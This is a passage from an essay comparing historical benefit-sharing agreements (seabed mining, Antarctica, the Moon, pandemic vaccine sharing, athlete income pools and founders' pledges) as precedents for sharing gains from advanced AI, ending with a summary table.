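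The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention turned the idea into detailed obligations. A company that wanted to mine the seabed would have to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company. The convention could also require miners to sell their technology to the authority's company. Miners would pay the authority either 5% of the market value of their metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a smaller charge plus a share of net proceeds that rose with their returns. The second option resembles the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for the windfall clause.

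The United States voted against the Convention and refused to sign it, and Britain and West Germany didn't sign either. President Reagan objected to the forced sale of technology, the limits on production and the power of other countries to amend the terms later without American consent. By 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force, but almost none of them could mine the deep seabed.

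Governments rewrote the mining terms in 1994, before anyone had mined commercially. The new agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It also replaced the detailed payment rates with general principles and reserved a seat on the authority's council for the United States if it joined. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty.

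The main rich countries had never agreed to the original terms, so they didn't break a promise when the terms were revised. The revised terms promised recipients less, but these countries were willing to sign them, so the change may well have left recipients better off. As at OpenAI, the terms were loosened years before any large payment was due.

The United States, the largest country outside the agreement, is now challenging it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. Other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration rights under the Convention. The seabed authority says nobody may mine there without its permission, while the American government says it isn't bound by a treaty it never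 joined.

So a company that had entered through the sharing system could try to avoid it by applying to a government outside it. An AI developer could do the same by moving its most valuable work to a country that hasn't signed the agreement. The 1980 law did include a small tax on seabed metals, meant for an international revenue-sharing fund, but Congress let the tax expire after ten years, before there was anything to tax. A promise to share gains can expire without being broken if it has an end date and the gains arrive later than expected.

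By the end of 2025 nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, so the treaty hadn't yet been tested by a miner with large profits to share. Control of seabed minerals is also much less dangerous than control of advanced AI, because a successful miner would make money but couldn't use the minerals to disarm its rivals. Countries also had decades to renegotiate because mining technology advanced so slowly.

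### Antarctica and the Moon

Seven of the twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them and reserved the right to make their own. The treaty left all these positions as they were, and nothing a country did in Antarctica while the treaty lasted could strengthen its claim. The signatories also banned military activity and allowed each other to inspect their bases. Britain and Argentina, whose claims overlap, fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both stayed in the treaty.

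The Antarctic Treaty said nothing about how to share minerals. Its members negotiated mining terms in 1988, but Australia and France turned against them, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. They found it easier to agree not to mine than to agree on how to divide the minerals, even though nobody knew what the minerals were worth.

This looks more like a precedent for a pause in AI development than for a division of the gains. It is a weak precedent even for that, because mining under the Antarctic ice would have been very expensive, so the signatories gave up little by agreeing not to do it. A drilling rig is also much harder to hide than AI development. And no signatory believed that a rival could gain control of the world by mining there first.

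The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to secure a share of the gains from the Moon's resources before anyone could collect them. It declares those resources the common heritage of mankind, and its members commit to setting up an international system, when mining is about to become feasible, for sharing the benefits. The members would have to agree on the rates later.

Only 17 countries now belong to the agreement. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia withdrew with effect from January 2024. In 1980 American supporters of space settlement campaigned against it because they feared that investors would stay away if they didn't know what they would owe. Since 2015 American law has allowed companies to own the resources they extract in space. More than fifty countries have signed the US-led Artemis Accords, non-binding principles under which extracting resources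 does not necessarily amount to claiming territory.

Leaving the terms vague therefore didn't make the Moon Agreement easy to join. Unlike the Asilomar AI principles, it was binding, and it left open how much members would have to share, which is unattractive to any country that might have gains to share. Its membership is consistent with the worry about adverse selection, since the countries most likely to mine the Moon stayed out. But nobody has mined the Moon yet, so the agreement, like the seabed treaty, is evidence only about who signs such deals and not about who would go on to share the gains.

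### Virus samples for vaccines

Poorer countries have bargained more successfully over influenza, because vaccine makers need their virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to laboratories that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO). Its government objected that foreign companies were using free samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians wouldn't be able to afford.

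WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries keep sharing samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a manufacturer that wants to use them signs a contract with the WHO. The manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, reserving another 10% at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the laboratory network also contribute about $28 million a year together. Like payments under the first bracket of the windfall clause, these small contributions keep the arrangement working before any large obligation falls due.

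When they sign, the parties don't know which virus will spread, where it will start or whose vaccine will work, but they do know which countries make vaccines. The agreement can work despite this because both sides give something from the beginning. A new strain can appear anywhere, so a company that broke its contract after one pandemic might want samples from the same countries before the next.

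There has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began, so nobody knows whether the promised vaccines would arrive. Two past vaccine shortages suggest that governments could be a bigger obstacle than companies. During the 2009 pandemic, the Australian manufacturer CSL had to meet Australia's needs before it could fill its American orders. In 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19, India halted most vaccine exports, including those from the Serum Institute, the main supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. Governments can interfere with AI companies in similar ways, as the American government did when it restricted who could use Anthropic's models.

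COVID-19 also fell outside the influenza framework, because a different kind of virus causes it. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 is meant to close this gap. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share. But when members adopted the agreement, they had not yet written the annex containing the rules for exchanging samples and benefits. They aimed to consider the annex at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and sixty must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

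The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO and stopped taking part in the negotiations. Here too, governments found it easier to agree on the principle of sharing than on each side's obligations, and an important producer stayed out.

Another difficulty is that companies can now design some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, without a physical sample. If anyone can download the sequence, the countries that shared it lose much of their bargaining power. The Netherlands would similarly lose its leverage over AI developers if they could get chip-making machines elsewhere.

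### Athletes and founders

Private deals come closer to the example of the two farmers on opposite banks of a river, because the people who sign them can have fairly similar chances of gaining. Most minor-league baseball players never reach the major leagues, while a few earn tens of millions of dollars. Pando Pooling, a company founded in 2017, arranges for groups of these players to share the risk. Each member agrees to pay about a tenth of any major-league earnings above a threshold into a pool, which the group divides.

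Suppose ten players each have a 10% chance of earning $20 million, and ignore the threshold. On his own, each player has a 90% chance of earning nothing in the major leagues. In the pool, a player gets nothing only if all ten fail, and the chance of that is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Each successful player still keeps at least $18 million. As in the example of the two great powers, sharing a small part of the prize provides a lot of the insurance.

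There is little public evidence on whether successful players pay. More is known about disputes over a related deal, in which an investor gives a young player cash for a share of his future earnings. Fernando Tatis Jr. reportedly took $2 million from the investment company Big League Advance for 10% of his later earnings. He then signed a contract worth $340 million, on which he would owe $34 million, and in 2025 he sued to cancel the deal with the company. Like the Russians who sold their vouchers, he had sold when he was short of money. But the company had also paid players who never succeeded, and it couldn't have done so if the successful ones were free to cancel their deals.

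Before the main event of the 2006 World Series of Poker, Jamie Gold promised half of any winnings to Crispin Leyser, who had helped him recruit celebrities for his sponsor. Gold won $12 million, and Leyser sued him over the promise. A judge kept the disputed half frozen at the casino, and the two men settled. The promise was worth something because a court could freeze the money before Gold spent it. Placing AI shares in trust from the start would have the same advantage.

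Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London in 2015, asks company founders to make a legally binding commitment to donate a percentage of what they personally receive when they sell their company. The total donated doesn't show how many members keep their word, because most start-ups never produce a valuable sale and the rest may take many years to do so. A compliance rate would have to count only the pledges that have fallen due.

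In all these private deals, the winner remains an ordinary person whom a court can order to pay. The deals are therefore a reasonable guide to promises by AI founders and employees, and perhaps to a windfall clause at a company that is very rich but still subject to the courts. They are a much weaker guide to promises by a government or company that no court could control.

### The cases compared

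The deals with the strongest enforcement are between private parties under a government. In most of the deals with the largest stakes, no one has had to hand over any gains.

| Case | What was uncertain at signing | Enforcement | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil fields on federal land | Which leases held the most oil | Courts and a federal agency | A majority could approve the agreement | Usually agreed before drilling; 82% of Wyoming's oil came from fully unitized fields in 1975 |
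| Oil fields in Texas | Less than before drilling, but companies disagreed about what leases were worth | Courts, once companies had signed | Holdouts could stay outside | Agreements were often late or partial; 20% of oil came from fully unitized fields in 1975 |
| Deep seabed | When mining would pay, and for whom | An international authority with no power over outsiders | Most countries, but not the United States | Members weakened the terms in 1994; no commercial mining by the end of 2025 |
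| Antarctica | What the minerals were worth | Mutual inspection | All the countries with claims, and both superpowers | Claims stayed frozen; members banned mining in 1991 |
| Moon | When mining would be possible, and on what terms | None yet for sharing | 17 countries, without the United States, Russia or China | No system for sharing benefits |
| Pandemic influenza | Which virus would spread and whose vaccine would work | Contracts with the WHO | Manufacturers that sign; influenza only | Yearly payments began; no pandemic has tested the vaccine promises |
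| Baseball pools | Which players would succeed | Courts | Players who join | Little public evidence on payment |
| Founders' pledges | Which companies would sell for a lot | A legally binding pledge | Only the founder's own proceeds | Some founders have donated; the share of due pledges paid is unclear |
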